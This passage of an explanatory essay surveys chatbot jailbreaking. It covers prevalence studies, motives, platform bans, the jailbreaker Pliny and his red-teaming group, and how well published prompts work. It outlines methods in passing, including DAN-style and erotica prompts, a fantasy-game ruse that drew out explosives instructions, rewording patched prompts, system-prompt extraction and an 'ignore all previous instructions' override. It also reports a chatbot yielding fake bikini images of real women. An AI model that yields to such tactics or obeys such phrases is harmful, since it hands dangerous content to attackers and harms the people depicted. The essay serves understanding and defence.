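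Researchers need records of conversations to find out how many people used shared prompts, since a collection of the prompts can't show this. Piet and colleagues note that privacy restrictions keep them from testing on the AI companies' own traffic, so outsiders have worked mainly with logs from free public chatbots whose users agreed to be recorded.

In *ToxicChat*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) examined 10,166 messages that people sent to an online demonstration of Vicuna, an open chatbot, between 30 March and 12 April 2023. They labelled 1.75 per cent, fewer than 180, as jailbreaks. Software first screened out messages that looked harmless, then people judged whether the users who sent the rest were deliberately trying to trick the chatbot. The sample is almost entirely in English and covers only two weeks, a month or two after DAN was in the news. It also includes only the first message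 of each conversation, so it misses anyone who began politely and worked up to a jailbreak.

For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from April 2023 to the end of April 2024 and collected just over a million conversations from about 205,000 IP addresses. Many of the jailbreaks were exact copies of prompts circulating online. The researchers counted the seven most prominent, which appeared 9,845 times. That is about 1 per cent of the total if they counted conversations, or 0.4 per cent if they counted individual messages. Either figure is a minimum, because it leaves out every other jailbreak, including any that users wrote themselves.

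These logs also include both heavy and occasional users. DAN, the prompt that made jailbreaking famous, had the most users of the seven, 531, who used it between four and five times each on average. Narotica, a much less widely known prompt, had only 211 users but was used more often than DAN, appearing 3,903 times, or more than 18 times per user. Narotica and two other prompts whose names also refer to sexual content account for about two thirds of the recorded uses.

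Zhao and colleagues counted a success when software flagged the chatbot's answer as toxic. DAN also had the lowest success rate of the seven by this measure, about 16 per cent, against 62 per cent for Narotica. The comparison exaggerates how badly DAN did, because such software easily flags erotica but would probably miss a made-up claim about the CIA.

*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) implies a higher estimate. It combined six datasets containing 2.2 million conversations and classed 110,229 of them, about 5 per cent, as successful or unsuccessful jailbreak attempts. A conversation counted as an attempt if software rated the user's side as toxic, and as a success if the chatbot's side was toxic too, whatever the user intended. This method would count someone who swears at a chatbot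 over a mistake, but might miss someone who politely asks it to play an AI without rules. The 5 per cent is therefore better understood as a measure of hostile or explicit conversation. Around 78,000 of the conversations also came from participants at DEF CON, a hacker conference, many of whom were there to test the models.

With that reservation, Creo and colleagues offer some support for the view that most jailbreakers are amateurs. They compared conversations on measures such as variety of vocabulary, predictability and ease of reading. Supposed jailbreak attempts were barely more complicated than ordinary chats, as were conversations from specialist communities compared with those of the general public.

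Zhao and colleagues also found that users' messages in the WildChat logs stayed about equally toxic over time, while the chatbot's answers became less toxic in June 2023. They attribute the drop mainly to an OpenAI update that month. This is a little surprising, because Shen and colleagues found that jailbreak prompts worked almost as often on the June version of GPT-3.5 as on its predecessor. Most likely the update made the model better at handling plainly toxic requests but did little to stop people who used prepared jailbreak prompts.

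All of these shares may overstate how common jailbreaking is in ordinary ChatGPT use. *JailbreakHunter* (2024), which describes a tool for finding jailbreaks in such logs, says people attempt them more often on anonymous public services than on commercial platforms. That is plausible, since OpenAI can suspend an account and WildChat didn't require one. In the two more careful counts, deliberate jailbreaking made up around 1 or 2 per cent of use on anonymous services in 2023 and early 2024. Even a much smaller share would mean many attempts on a service with hundreds of millions of users.

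### Reddit closes r/ChatGPTJailbreak

The forum that Shen and colleagues studied grew from 13,500 members at the time of their study to more than 229,000 by December 2025. Reddit then banned it. The technology news site PiunikaWeb (2025) reported on 18 December that members had received no warning. According to a notice on the page, the forum had broken Rule 8, which prohibits interfering with the normal use of Reddit.

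That rule was a strange choice, because a prompt that gets ChatGPT to misbehave does nothing to Reddit. PiunikaWeb reported that some people speculated the prompts might affect Reddit's deals to share data with companies such as OpenAI. A few days later, WIRED reported that members had been exchanging ways to make Google's Gemini alter the clothing in photographs of women. According to The Star (2025), a Kenyan newspaper, one user posted a picture of a woman in a sari and asked others to put her in a bikini, and another replied with a fake image. Reddit removed both after WIRED alerted it.

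A Reddit spokesperson said that the site's rules prohibit non-consensual intimate images, "including the behavior in question". But Reddit banned the forum under its "don't break the site" rule, according to both the notice and the WIRED text reproduced in Briefly's *Google's and OpenAI's Chatbots Can Strip Women in Photos Down to Bikinis*. The images may have brought the forum to Reddit's attention, but Reddit did not publicly give them as its reason for closing it.

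X was tightening its rules at the same time. The jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator noticed that new terms of service, due to take effect on 15 January 2026, prohibited jailbreaking and prompt injection intended to override safety controls. Users who broke the rule could lose their accounts. The terms also cover Grok, X's built-in chatbot, so the ban may be aimed mainly at people who jailbreak it. PiunikaWeb said the major platforms' actions looked coordinated, and added that GitHub, where programmers share code, was removing collections of prompts. PiunikaWeb offered no evidence that the companies had consulted one another, and the rules they cited had little in common.

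After r/ChatGPTJailbreak was banned, its members soon began moving to Discord and to decentralised platforms that no single company controls. In 2023, prompts had spread in the opposite direction, from Discord servers to public websites. Anyone could read the forum and see its member count, but Discord servers require an invitation, so it is harder to know how many people are jailbreaking chatbots in 2026 than it was when the forum was open.

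## Why do people do it?

The makers of DAN gave reporters reasons ranging from fun to annoyance at the filters, but reporters spoke to only a handful of them. *Summon a demon and bind it* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2025) is a more methodical study, based on interviews with 28 people who deliberately drew unwanted output from language models. It appeared in a journal in January 2025, but the interviews took place in December 2022 and January 2023, so they record what people thought in ChatGPT's first two months.

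### Twenty-eight interviews

Inie and colleagues first approached the people who took part most in online discussions and demonstrations of jailbreaking. At the end of each interview they asked who else they should talk to, a method sociologists call snowball sampling. This suited a small scene, in which one participant thought perhaps a dozen people on Twitter were really active. The participants they thank include Simon Willison, who named prompt injection, and Riley Goodside, who drew attention to it.

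The others included professors, a game designer, an artist, a professional security tester, someone who handled inventory at a cannabis farm and someone out of work. Their employers included Microsoft and Google. Half the participants had a postgraduate degree. The researchers approached 12 practitioners who were not men, but only four agreed to talk.

Inie and colleagues used grounded theory, a method for studying subjects that little is known about. Researchers build an explanation from what people tell them rather than starting with a hypothesis. They analyse interviews as they go and use each one to shape the next. After the first conversation, Inie and colleagues realised that they needed concrete examples, so they prioritised asking participants to share their screens and demonstrate an attack. They attached 265 tags to more than 2,000 passages, sorted the tags into 16 groups and worked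 out how the groups were related. They considered 28 interviews enough because by then new ones were adding little.

This method can show that a motive exists but not how common it is, and the authors mostly avoid giving numbers. In the paper, "most" means more than 14 of the 28 participants, and "many" means between seven and 13. The authors also invited one early interviewee to help with the analysis, presumably Jonathan Stray, whose name appears among both the authors and the participants.

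### What to call it

Participants had no agreed name for what they were doing. Six called it prompt engineering, four red-teaming, four prompt injection and only two jailbreaking. Participants also used at least 18 other terms, including "fairness evaluation" and "spellcasting". One participant said it felt like hacking only in the sense of hacking at something with a machete.

The magical vocabulary came from Twitter group chats, where people called prompts spells and models demons. One participant who liked it thought it kept people honest by reminding them that they didn't understand what they were playing with. When participants used other comparisons, they most often described the model as a fortress, with walls and guards to get past.

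"Summon a Demon and Bind It" calls the activity "LLM (large language model) red teaming" for five reasons: it tests limits, means no harm, is manual, depends on other people's work and involves an alchemist's willingness to mix things and see what happens. The name reflects how cooperative the scene was, because a military red team plays the enemy in an exercise but belongs to the same army as the side it opposes.

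It fits less well in other respects. Many participants were just playing rather than looking for weaknesses. The paper also includes harmlessness and open sharing in its definition of red-teaming, which excludes a person who kept a jailbreak secret in order to commit fraud. Its finding that the activity is "non-malicious" therefore describes the people chosen for the study and is not evidence about jailbreakers in general.

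### Curiosity, play and worry

Most participants attacked models in their own time because they enjoyed it. More than half said they did it simply for fun, and one asked why it needed a purpose. One participant would wonder whether a model would do a particular thing, then spend an hour or two on trial and error without meaning to. Some used models as a new medium for making art.

Their fun could be very mild. One man couldn't get a model to write a fight scene between Tolkien's Tom Bombadil and Drax, presumably the Marvel character, so he asked for a story in which they sat in the woods and discussed their feelings. The story ended in manly hugs, and he found it funnier than the fight would have been. Others set themselves challenges, such as getting a model to recommend cannibalism or explain how to raise the dead. One participant had friends and family play too.

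Many participants were also worried about the technology, though often not about the widely reported offensive answers. One thought that offensive text mattered commercially, for example in a customer service bot, but doubted that it mattered much beyond that. Participants were more concerned about misinformation, automated hacking and products that act on whatever text they receive. One had explained an attack to someone who then tried it on a website that generated children's stories, and the site produced pictures of people with their heads cut off. Another wanted his jailbreaks to convince people that Sam Altman did not have OpenAI's models under control, and that the models would fail at once against a clever opponent.

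Work and reputation mattered as well. Some participants were already professional red-teamers. A researcher in language processing thought he needed to understand the new models quickly to stay in the field, and another participant said, "I want somebody to hire me to do this." Someone else recalled a tweet, seen by about 100,000 people, in which ChatGPT rewrote the rap song "Baby Got Back" in the style of the *Canterbury Tales*. A former improvisational comedian considered posting the results and responding to the audience part of the game. Alex Albert, the student who ran Jailbreak Chat, told Fortune in April 2023 that his newsletter on prompts had several thousand followers. Inie and colleagues do not list prize money among the motives, though AI companies now pay some outsiders for reporting flaws.

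These motives overlapped a good deal. The participant who described the children's story website also enjoyed getting models to suggest crimes, and he wanted developers to know about prompt injection because some products were not safe to build without a fix for it.

### Learning from one another

Participants learned mostly by watching each other on Twitter, Reddit, Discord and Slack. One compared the group chats to improvised comedy, because somebody would post something odd and others would adapt it. They were careful about credit. One interrupted the interviewer to say that most of the examples in his well-known blog post were other people's and he had only collected and analysed them.

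Professionals learned from the amateurs too. One professional red team started with a methodical framework from academic research. When it moved on to newer systems, it started over and built a set of tools by trial and error, much as Twitter users had been doing for months. Professionals also had their own invitation-only Slack group that accepted red-teamers from any employer.

Hardly anyone kept good records. Participants described jumbled notes and ideas in their heads, and many thought they ought to be more organised. A few were well organised, including one who scored models in a spreadsheet. Outside the professional teams, most people spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on an attack. Careful records were perhaps of little use, because companies blocked methods from week to week.

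### Ordinary users who meet a refusal

Unlike the people in these interviews, most people who try to get past a refusal probably haven't thought a lot about attacking chatbots. Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, surveyed 906 people in Britain who used a chatbot at least once a week. They recruited these users in June and July 2024 from a sample of 3,270 adults chosen to match the population by age, sex and ethnicity.

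Chatbots had refused a request from 351 of the 906 regular users surveyed, and 231 of those people had tried to get the answer anyway. That is about a quarter of regular users, or roughly 9 per cent of all adults in the sample. Researchers found a much lower figure in chatbot logs, 1 or 2 per cent, but they were measuring the share of use rather than the share of users. Someone who argued with ChatGPT once in a year would be counted in the survey but would add only one conversation to a log.

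The survey also defined jailbreaking very broadly, as any attempt to obtain something the chatbot had at first refused. This could include rephrasing a question the chatbot had misunderstood. One respondent described doing that, and added that they had been "doing nothing wrong". Grosse and Ebert doubt that "jailbreaking" is the right word, and suggest that most of these people were exploring a new technology.

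Survey respondents could choose more than one of three motives, and they chose them about equally often: testing the chatbot's limits (129 people), entertainment (121) and wanting particular information (120). The main difference from the interviews is the interest in information, since interviewees usually cared more about whether the model would answer than about what the answer contained. Women made up 42 per cent of the regular users but only 26 per cent of those who pushed past a refusal, so the interviews may have included few women partly because fewer women do this.

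### Fiction and sexual role-play

One of the survey's respondents was writing a book with a chatbot's help and had trouble with a gory scene. Fiction writers like this one may be interested in the safeguards only as an obstacle.

Kieserman, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Caught in a Mafia Romance*, studied such users on Character.AI, where people create characters for others to chat with. They read 2,468 character descriptions and 2,078 posts from Reddit forums about the service. Among the most popular characters, 63 per cent were written as having an intimate relationship with the user, often in a plot borrowed from romantic fiction, such as a romance with a mafia boss. Others let users continue the story of a television programme or game.

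Some users complained that characters became sexual when they didn't want them to. Far more complained that the company's filters blocked sexual scenes they did want, because the filters could cut off a reply halfway through or just as a scene reached its climax. They also found the filters inconsistent, since characters could still make degrading remarks about people's gender or disabilities. Some asked on Reddit how to get round the filters, and others showed off their results and received compliments. Kieserman and colleagues presume that the company tightened its filters because so many of its users were minors. The company announced in October 2025 that it would ban under-18s. Adults writing love stories and children evading a protection meant for them may therefore have asked for the same advice on the same forum.

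It is hard to tell how many people jailbreak chatbots for sex. *Me and My Bot* (2026) found that sexual role-play was the main subject of fewer than 8 per cent of posts about relationships with chatbots in Reddit communities for AI companions. Romance and companionship each accounted for about six times as many. But some of those communities ban explicit material, and each post was counted under only one subject, so the 8 per cent excludes posts mainly about companionship that also mentioned sex. The heavy use of Narotica and similar prompts in the WildChat logs suggests that the proportions may be very different in private.

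Jailbreak counts also miss people who switch to chatbots without filters and so no longer need a jailbreak. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) quotes a user who became frustrated with Character.AI's filters and looked for chatbots that had none.

These users mostly want fiction. Some members of r/ChatGPTJailbreak instead exchanged ways to get chatbots to produce images of real women in bikinis, and their requests harmed those women.

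### Objections to political and moral limits

Some of DAN's makers complained of censorship, but there is little systematic evidence on how many people jailbreak chatbots out of principle. Grosse and Ebert did not list this motive in their survey, so respondents would have had to write it in.

Participants in the 2022 and 2023 interviews talked about moral limits. Two described ethics or morality as "baked into" the model by its developers. Others disliked the effect on the model's prose. One complained of bland, waffling answers, and another called this "incurable LinkedIn brain". These complaints are partly about style, and a person can find a chatbot preachy without disagreeing with its politics.

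Political motives are clearer when people try to expose automated accounts. *Ignore All Previous Instructions: Jailbreaking as a de-escalatory peace building practise* (2026) describes users who do this to social media accounts they suspect are bots, and presents it as a form of peace-building. These users object to whoever runs the account, though, and overriding that person's instructions is closer to prompt injection than to jailbreaking.

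### Criminal users

Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, looked for criminal users on the forums where they talk to each other. They started with 97,895 AI-related threads from November 2022 to December 2025, read about 3,200 of them closely, and later added material up to July 2026.

There was demand for jailbroken models. Until late 2024, sellers advertised "Dark AI" services on most of the major cybercrime forums, usually as language models with the safeguards removed. One early advertisement offered anonymity and help with anything illegal. Many forum members asked for free access. But Hughes and colleagues found very little discussion of whether the services were useful, and even WormGPT, the best known, never appeared in as many as 25 threads at a time.

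Forum members who did use AI mostly chose ordinary commercial products. They had more success with spam, fake social media accounts and romance scams than with hacking, and beginners gained little because ready-made attack tools already existed. Hughes and colleagues think the safeguards have had some effect. They also think the role of jailbroken models as hacking tutors is overstated, because newcomers to these forums want company and belonging as much as technical knowledge. In this, the newcomers resemble the people who swap prompts on Twitter.

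Hughes and colleagues examined what people wrote and did not try to establish whether anyone had committed a crime. They also left out organised crime groups and governments. A fraudster with a working jailbreak would have little reason to describe it on a forum, so the lack of reported results is only moderate evidence that the tools were useless.

### Hacker, hobbyist or researcher?

In 2023 Fortune described the community as anonymous Reddit users, tech workers and university professors. That description identifies them, but newspapers and companies often want a label that also explains why they jailbreak chatbots.

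The labels "hacker", "hobbyist" and "researcher" could all fit one person in a single week. "Hacker" suggests technical skill and perhaps a crime. Some of the 28 interviewees had the skill, but only three called what they did hacking, and many attacks required only writing. "Hobbyist" suits most of them better, since they worked unpaid in short sessions, but it leaves out the professionals and makes the worried ones sound less serious than they were. Several were researchers by profession, but the label overstates how methodical the group was, since most kept no proper record of what they had tried.

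The novelist with the gory scene and the Character.AI user whose love story stopped mid-sentence are customers who want the product to do something it won't, and none of the labels fits them.

The interviews leave out most of these people because the researchers looked for those already discussing jailbreaks in public. People willing to be interviewed also tend to explain themselves favourably, and someone planning a fraud would be unlikely to agree to a recorded video call about it. Inie and colleagues acknowledge that participants were unlikely to admit to anything illegal. The interviews took place in January 2023, so they also can't represent people who joined after DAN became famous.

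## How do independent jailbreakers publicise what they find?

OpenAI introduced its GPT-4o model on 13 May 2024. About four hours later, an anonymous X user called Pliny the Prompter posted a prompt that jailbroke it. According to VentureBeat (2024), a technology news site that interviewed him soon afterwards, anyone could paste the prompt into ChatGPT and have it write explicit song lyrics or attempt a diagnosis from an X-ray.

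Pliny the Liberator is probably the best-known independent jailbreaker. DAN's makers posted a new version when the old one stopped working, but Pliny tends to post when a company releases a new model. That is a good time to get attention, because reporters are already writing about the model and the company has just described its safeguards.

### From launch to headline

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight models (ones that anyone can download and run) since 2019. According to *New OpenAI models are jailbreaked on day 1* (Gülen, 2025), the company claimed that the models resisted jailbreaks, but Pliny got past their safeguards within hours.

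OpenAI had also put the larger model through "worst-case fine-tuning" in biology and cyber security, which is extra training that shows how much harm a model could do if somebody altered it for that purpose. The test is based on the assumption that the safeguards are already gone, so a jailbreak doesn't contradict its results, although it does contradict a claim that the model resists jailbreaks. Someone who read only the headline would probably miss the difference.

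Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 got similar coverage in June 2026. Its classifiers screened for risky requests about cyber security, chemistry and biology, and passed them to another model, Claude Opus 4.8. Less than 48 hours after the launch, Pliny claimed on X to have "liberated" Fable 5 with a combination of techniques. The Argentine news site Infobae attributed the claim to him and noted that Anthropic had not yet commented. Schneier on Security presented it as fact in the title *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026), as Gülen had done in the headline about gpt-oss. When a company doesn't reply, early news stories can draw only on the jailbreaker's account.

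Even when a company patches a jailbreak, the jailbreaker may dispute that the patch worked. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI had patched the GPT-4o prompt, but Pliny told the site that, as far as he knew, no company had ever fully patched one of his jailbreaks. He said that if someone told him a prompt had stopped working, he could get it working again by retrying it a few times or changing a couple of words. OpenAI may well have blocked the exact wording without fixing the underlying weakness. In their 2023 tests, Shen and colleagues also found that small changes could make blocked prompts work again.

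Pliny's retries are also a reason to be careful with screenshots. A prompt that works one time in five will still produce a convincing screenshot. The screenshot doesn't show how many attempts came before it, whether the answer was accurate or what else the technique would unlock, and researchers have had to test those things separately. Publishing the prompt, as Pliny did with GPT-4o, is better evidence because other people can try it, but it gives a working jailbreak to people who couldn't have written one. Pliny has not always published his methods, and he withheld one in July 2026.

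### "Every model within hours"

Pliny's followers and admirers then spread the news. The blog post *The man who breaks every AI in hours* puts his following on X at more than 100,000. It also quotes a 21 January 2025 post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned that AI could destroy humanity, which said that "No AI company on Earth can stop Pliny" for 24 hours. The blogger took this as criticism of the companies rather than of Pliny, and added that no model from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or xAI had lasted a day.

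This record is hard to check because it consists largely of successes that Pliny announced himself, and because people don't agree on what counts as breaking a model. On X, a narrow jailbreak that unblocks song lyrics can look the same as a universal one that unblocks weapons questions. Infobae put the Fable 5 jailbreak at barely a day after the model's release, which is too imprecise to show whether the model lasted 24 hours.

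In 2024, Pliny told VentureBeat that the hardest systems to jailbreak were those that accepted only speech, or whose filters deleted the whole conversation when triggered. His four-hour jailbreak of GPT-4o had led to the interview, but he put that model among the easiest, along with Google's Gemini Pro and Anthropic's Claude Haiku.

### Who is Pliny?

He took his name from Pliny the Elder, the Roman admiral and naturalist who sailed towards Vesuvius during its eruption in AD 79 and died there. He told VentureBeat that he admired the Roman's curiosity and bravery, and that a beer called Pliny the Elder was also one of his favourites. He has kept his identity secret. The podcast Latent Space presented *Jailbreaking AGI* (2025), released on 16 December, as the first major interview with him and a collaborator called John V. The producers altered both men's voices.

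It isn't clear when Pliny began jailbreaking. The usual date is May 2023, when VentureBeat says he started his Discord server, BASI PROMPT1NG, but his own recollections fit the second half of the year better. In a 2024 interview with VentureBeat, he said he had started "about 9 months ago", which would be around August 2023, and had never jailbroken anything before. He also recalled that the server's first members challenged one another to extract the instructions from custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users set up for particular tasks. OpenAI didn't introduce those until November 2023. He may have opened the server in May and the challenges may have come later, or the nine months may have been a guess.

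Press reports also give two accounts of why he went public. Infobae, citing a report in TIME magazine, wrote that he began sharing his techniques after several companies ignored private warnings about flaws. In 2024 he had given VentureBeat a more personal reason, saying he intensely disliked being told he couldn't do something. He described a new jailbreak as a victory over all the researchers and resources on the other side. Both accounts may be true, but the first makes publication a last resort, and Infobae doesn't identify the companies or say when he warned them. Preamble, by contrast, could reproduce the email it had sent to OpenAI about prompt injection.

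Besides jailbreaks, he publishes system prompts he has extracted from chatbots and keeps a public collection of his own prompts. According to Infobae, he argues that as AI tools become more important in society, people have a right to know the principles that govern the answers they get.

### The BASI server

The BASI server began with Pliny and a few friends from Twitter who had noticed his early posts. They invented red-teaming games for one another, much like the group chats that Inie and colleagues' interviewees described. Pliny told VentureBeat that the server was meant to raise awareness, teach people about prompts, advance AI research and ultimately bring about "Benevolent ASI" (artificial superintelligence), which is presumably the source of its name.

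The server also had a channel for sexual and other adult material, and members posted AI-generated pictures of Taylor Swift drinking alcohol. VentureBeat pointed out that the pictures were not indecent, but they did show that members had got round an image generator's rule against depicting public figures. When VentureBeat raised deepfakes, Pliny asked whether the user, the company or the model was responsible if someone requested "a pop star drinking" and the picture happened to look like Swift. That is a fair question about accidental likenesses, but it applies less well to people who set out to produce a picture of Swift.

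Estimates of the server's size differ by a factor of two. Infobae gave more than 20,000 members in June 2026, while Latent Space had given 40,000 six months earlier, in show notes that spell BASI as "Bossy", apparently by ear. It is more likely that Infobae repeated an older figure than that BASI shrank. Neither number measures how many people are active. On r/ChatGPTJailbreak, only a tiny fraction of members had posted the prompts that Shen and colleagues collected.

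### Going through a reporter

A hacker using the name Amadon took his jailbreak to the news site TechCrunch. He had got ChatGPT to explain how to make explosives by telling it that they were playing a game in a fantasy world where its guidelines didn't apply. GZERO Media's *An explosive ChatGPT hack* reports that OpenAI did not comment. GZERO's staff also asked ChatGPT directly about explosives, and it refused, which at least confirmed that Amadon had got past a real restriction.

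Amadon called his approach social engineering, the security term for getting past a system by deceiving people rather than breaking the technology. He told TechCrunch that once the guardrails were gone, there was no limit to what a person could ask for. That is as sweeping as anything Pliny has posted, so jailbreakers who go to the press don't necessarily make more modest claims. But a reporter can ask an expert to check the chatbot's answer and can leave dangerous details out of the article, and nobody does either before a post appears on X.

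Alex Albert, the student who ran Jailbreak Chat in 2023, worked more like an editor. Visitors to the site voted on prompts, so a prompt could become known there even if its author had no followers.

### How jailbreakers earn a reputation

An anonymous jailbreaker can't point to a degree or an employer, but other people can see whether the prompts work and how soon they appeared after a launch. The skill is hard to certify except by showing results. Pliny told VentureBeat that his strengths were creativity, practice and an eye for patterns, and the blog post about him says he has no coding background. According to Latent Space, he and John V consider jailbreaking 99 per cent intuition and "bonding" with the model.

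Being the first to find something also matters. Latent Space credits Pliny with predicting how attackers would misuse Claude 11 months before Anthropic disclosed a case of it. Its show notes also claim that hackers knew how to wear down a model over a long conversation years before academics "discovered" the technique. As with prompt injection in 2022, it is hard to establish who was first because much of the early work took place in private chats.

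Pliny also puts a decorative dividing line in many of his prompts as a signature. According to the podcast Latent Space, language models have absorbed it so thoroughly that it now appears unprompted in WhatsApp messages. If so, people must have copied his prompts widely enough for them to end up in training data. But the claim is a boast on his behalf, and an odd line in a chatbot's reply could have other causes.

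### From hobby to paid work

In early 2023 one of Inie and colleagues' interviewees said he wanted to be hired to attack language models. By the following year Pliny was living on contract work, some of it red-teaming, he told VentureBeat. He said AI companies had contacted him and been "quite impressed". As far as he knew, no government or private contractor had tried to buy a jailbreak from him. He had received warnings from AI companies but no bans, and he thought most of them regarded public jailbreaking as a service to them.

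His best-documented income is a grant. On 26 June 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz named him as one of eight recipients in the third round of a programme for AI work outside the major laboratories. Radovanovic and Bornstein (2025), in *Advancing Open Source AI Through Benchmarks and Bold Experimentation*, describe his subject as the boundaries of AI systems and techniques for writing prompts. They don't state the amount, but they say it is a grant, not an investment, so the firm gets no share in anything he sells.

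Infobae reported that Marc Andreessen, one of the firm's founders, had supported Pliny financially, which could refer to the same grant or a separate gift. It also reported that Pliny had worked with OpenAI on strengthening its safeguards. Pliny's own description of his contract work is consistent with this, but he didn't name a client. TIME put the anonymous jailbreaker on its 2025 list of the most influential people in AI.

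The same round of grants went to two other people who experiment on models in public under online names. Janus explores what Radovanovic and Bornstein call the philosophical and creative frontiers of AI consciousness. Andy Ayrey runs Truth Terminal, a partly autonomous AI agent. Neither description mentions defeating safeguards, so Janus and Ayrey are closer to the interviewees who treated models as an artistic medium than to Pliny.

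Pliny also leads BT6, a group that sells this kind of testing to AI laboratories, businesses and governments. Latent Space reports that BT6 has 28 members, or "operators", whom it vets for skill and integrity. BT6's *Frontier AI Red Team* lists 27. Besides chatbot prompts, the group's services cover deepfakes, robots, tampering with training data and whether a model gives away information about chemical or biological weapons.

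BT6 claims to have reported more than 4,000 vulnerabilities and to have over 160 years of combined experience. Nobody outside the group appears to have audited either number. Even if all 27 members had started jailbreaking ChatGPT on the day it was released, they would have had just over 100 years of experience between them by October 2026, so some must have brought experience from other work. The vulnerabilities probably include ordinary software bugs.

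Jamieson O'Reilly, a member of BT6, came to jailbreaking from a career in security, whereas Pliny made a career of jailbreaking itself. O'Reilly's professional biography, *Jamieson O'Reilly*, lists expertise in social engineering and in writing software that exploits security flaws. He is also co-founder and chief executive of Aether AI, which sells AI agents that imitate attackers. Clients who hire BT6 get people with both backgrounds, and may also learn about a weakness before it is publicised to 100,000 people on X.

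BT6's commercial work fits awkwardly with its principles. According to Latent Space, the group has no interest in a project if it can't release the data openly, and its leaders turned down corporate work and a $30,000 challenge from Anthropic partly for that reason. Yet BT6's site offers customers "Total discretion", and a company paying for that would presumably not want its failures made public. The group may publish its techniques while keeping clients' results private, or it may have relaxed its policy.

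### The argument for doing it in public

Pliny argues for openness because he thinks guardrails don't work. He told VentureBeat that he hoped his jailbreaks would make people realise that content filters were "relatively fruitless endeavors". According to Latent Space, he and John V call guardrails security theatre. They argue that locking down one company's model achieves little when open models are nearly as capable, and that real safety work belongs in the physical world and in the wider systems around a model. They also want researchers to share data and study how models work internally.

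He also thinks the filters do harm by blocking humour, songs, and medical and financial analysis, which he counts as benefits of a jailbreak. He would prefer to remove what he calls the "chains" altogether, both for transparency and free information and because he thinks that would make a future conflict between humans and sentient AI less likely. Few people who complained about ChatGPT's filters in 2023 went that far.

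He replied to people who consider jailbreaking dangerous that responsible red-teaming is the best chance of finding harmful vulnerabilities and patching them in time. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of his argument, because if filters are fruitless and companies never fully patch his jailbreaks, publishing another one does little to protect anybody. The argument is stronger if the jailbreaks are meant to inform someone other than the model's developer. A hospital or bank that sees how easily a chatbot can be jailbroken might decide not to rely on it for anything important, even if the developer never fixes the flaw.

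### The charge of spectacle

Launch-day announcements get attention for being quick and shocking. Someone who spent a fortnight measuring how often a technique worked, and whether the answers were correct, would publish after most reporters had moved on. Failed attempts make no news. BT6 also has a commercial reason to keep the announcements dramatic, because its site advertises Pliny as "infamous for breaking every frontier model within hours of release". The announcements are therefore a poor guide to how well safeguards generally perform, though this doesn't mean that particular jailbreaks are fake.

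Some of the criticism comes from people who might have been expected to take Pliny the Liberator's side. 0dev's *Reddit Post Criticizes Prominent AI Jailbreaker 'Pliny the Liberator' for Overhyped Exploits* summarises a complaint by an anonymous cyber security professional who called Pliny's work "slop" and said that it relied on basic, outdated techniques. This is one person's opinion, reported second-hand. Even if the critic is right about the techniques, an old trick that works on a new model is still worth knowing about because it shows that the developer did not stop an attack it could have prepared for, though it is weaker evidence of the jailbreaker's skill.

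The critic also objected that sensational jailbreaks frighten the public and could lead to strict rules that hurt open models and people who run AI on their own computers. Pliny would presumably dislike that outcome too, since he wants fewer restrictions on AI and his grant came from a programme set up to support open-source work.

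## Do the published methods work, and what do they unlock?

A jailbreak makes its user more capable only when the chatbot's answer adds something to the tools and information already available. Someone who uses a jailbreak copied from a forum to ask for a poison recipe may still be refused, or may get a recipe that is wrong or already in a library book. Most tests check only whether the chatbot answered, because counting refusals is easier than having a toxicologist check a poison recipe.

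### How published prompts age

Early users of DAN found that a prompt could stop working within days. Piet and colleagues studied how this turnover affects defenders. They collected 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 ordinary messages from February to December 2023, and used the first month's data to train a detector, a program that tries to spot jailbreaks before they reach a chatbot. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2 per cent at first to 5.5 per cent nine months later.

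The old detector still caught about 95 per cent of jailbreaks, so they had changed, but not much. When the researchers retrained it every week on its own predictions, without anyone checking them, it caught 99.7 per cent over the whole period and wrongly flagged one ordinary message in a thousand.

The change may look slow partly because of how the researchers built the collection. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks came from Jailbreak Chat, Alex Albert's website, which recorded votes for each prompt but not how often people used it. The researchers assumed that half of users would favour the prompts with the most votes and half would favour those gaining votes fastest, then drew ten prompts at random for each day on that basis. Those 3,000 entries contain only 76 different prompts, so the same ones must have come up repeatedly.

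A detector's miss rate is also different from a prompt's success rate, because a detector can miss a new prompt that still fails on the chatbot. Piet and colleagues think successful jailbreaks changed because companies trained their models to resist the old ones. That is plausible, and Shen and colleagues found that most of their prompts stopped working on GPT-3.5 in November 2023. But the detector results don't show how quickly any particular prompt stopped working.

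The detector had been trained on forum posts. It did far worse on software-generated attacks, which were not in its training data, than on other forum posts. Of the software-generated attacks that got a harmful answer from a small open model, it caught 10 per cent of one type and 14 per cent of another.

The researchers also found that many published prompts unlocked less than they were reputed to. They reviewed 2,674 prompts from Shen and colleagues' collection and confirmed only about 900 as universal jailbreaks. They set aside more than 1,000 as role-play stories, often long, that could produce explicit material but couldn't be combined with any other forbidden question.

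### Two per cent of trials

*PrompTrend* (Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues, 2025) tested newer prompts on newer models. The researchers gathered prompts from Discord, Reddit, GitHub and security forums between January and May 2025 and removed near-duplicates, which left 198. Software then reworded each prompt in 71 ways, and the researchers tried these versions on nine commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

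The models produced harmful content in 2.0 per cent of trials. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had the lowest rate, 0.6 per cent, and Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet the highest, 4.1 per cent. The models clearly refused in 52.9 per cent of trials. In another 44.9 per cent, which the researchers called neutral, the model complied partly or gave an ambiguous answer. Wei and colleagues used a looser test and might have counted some of these as successes.

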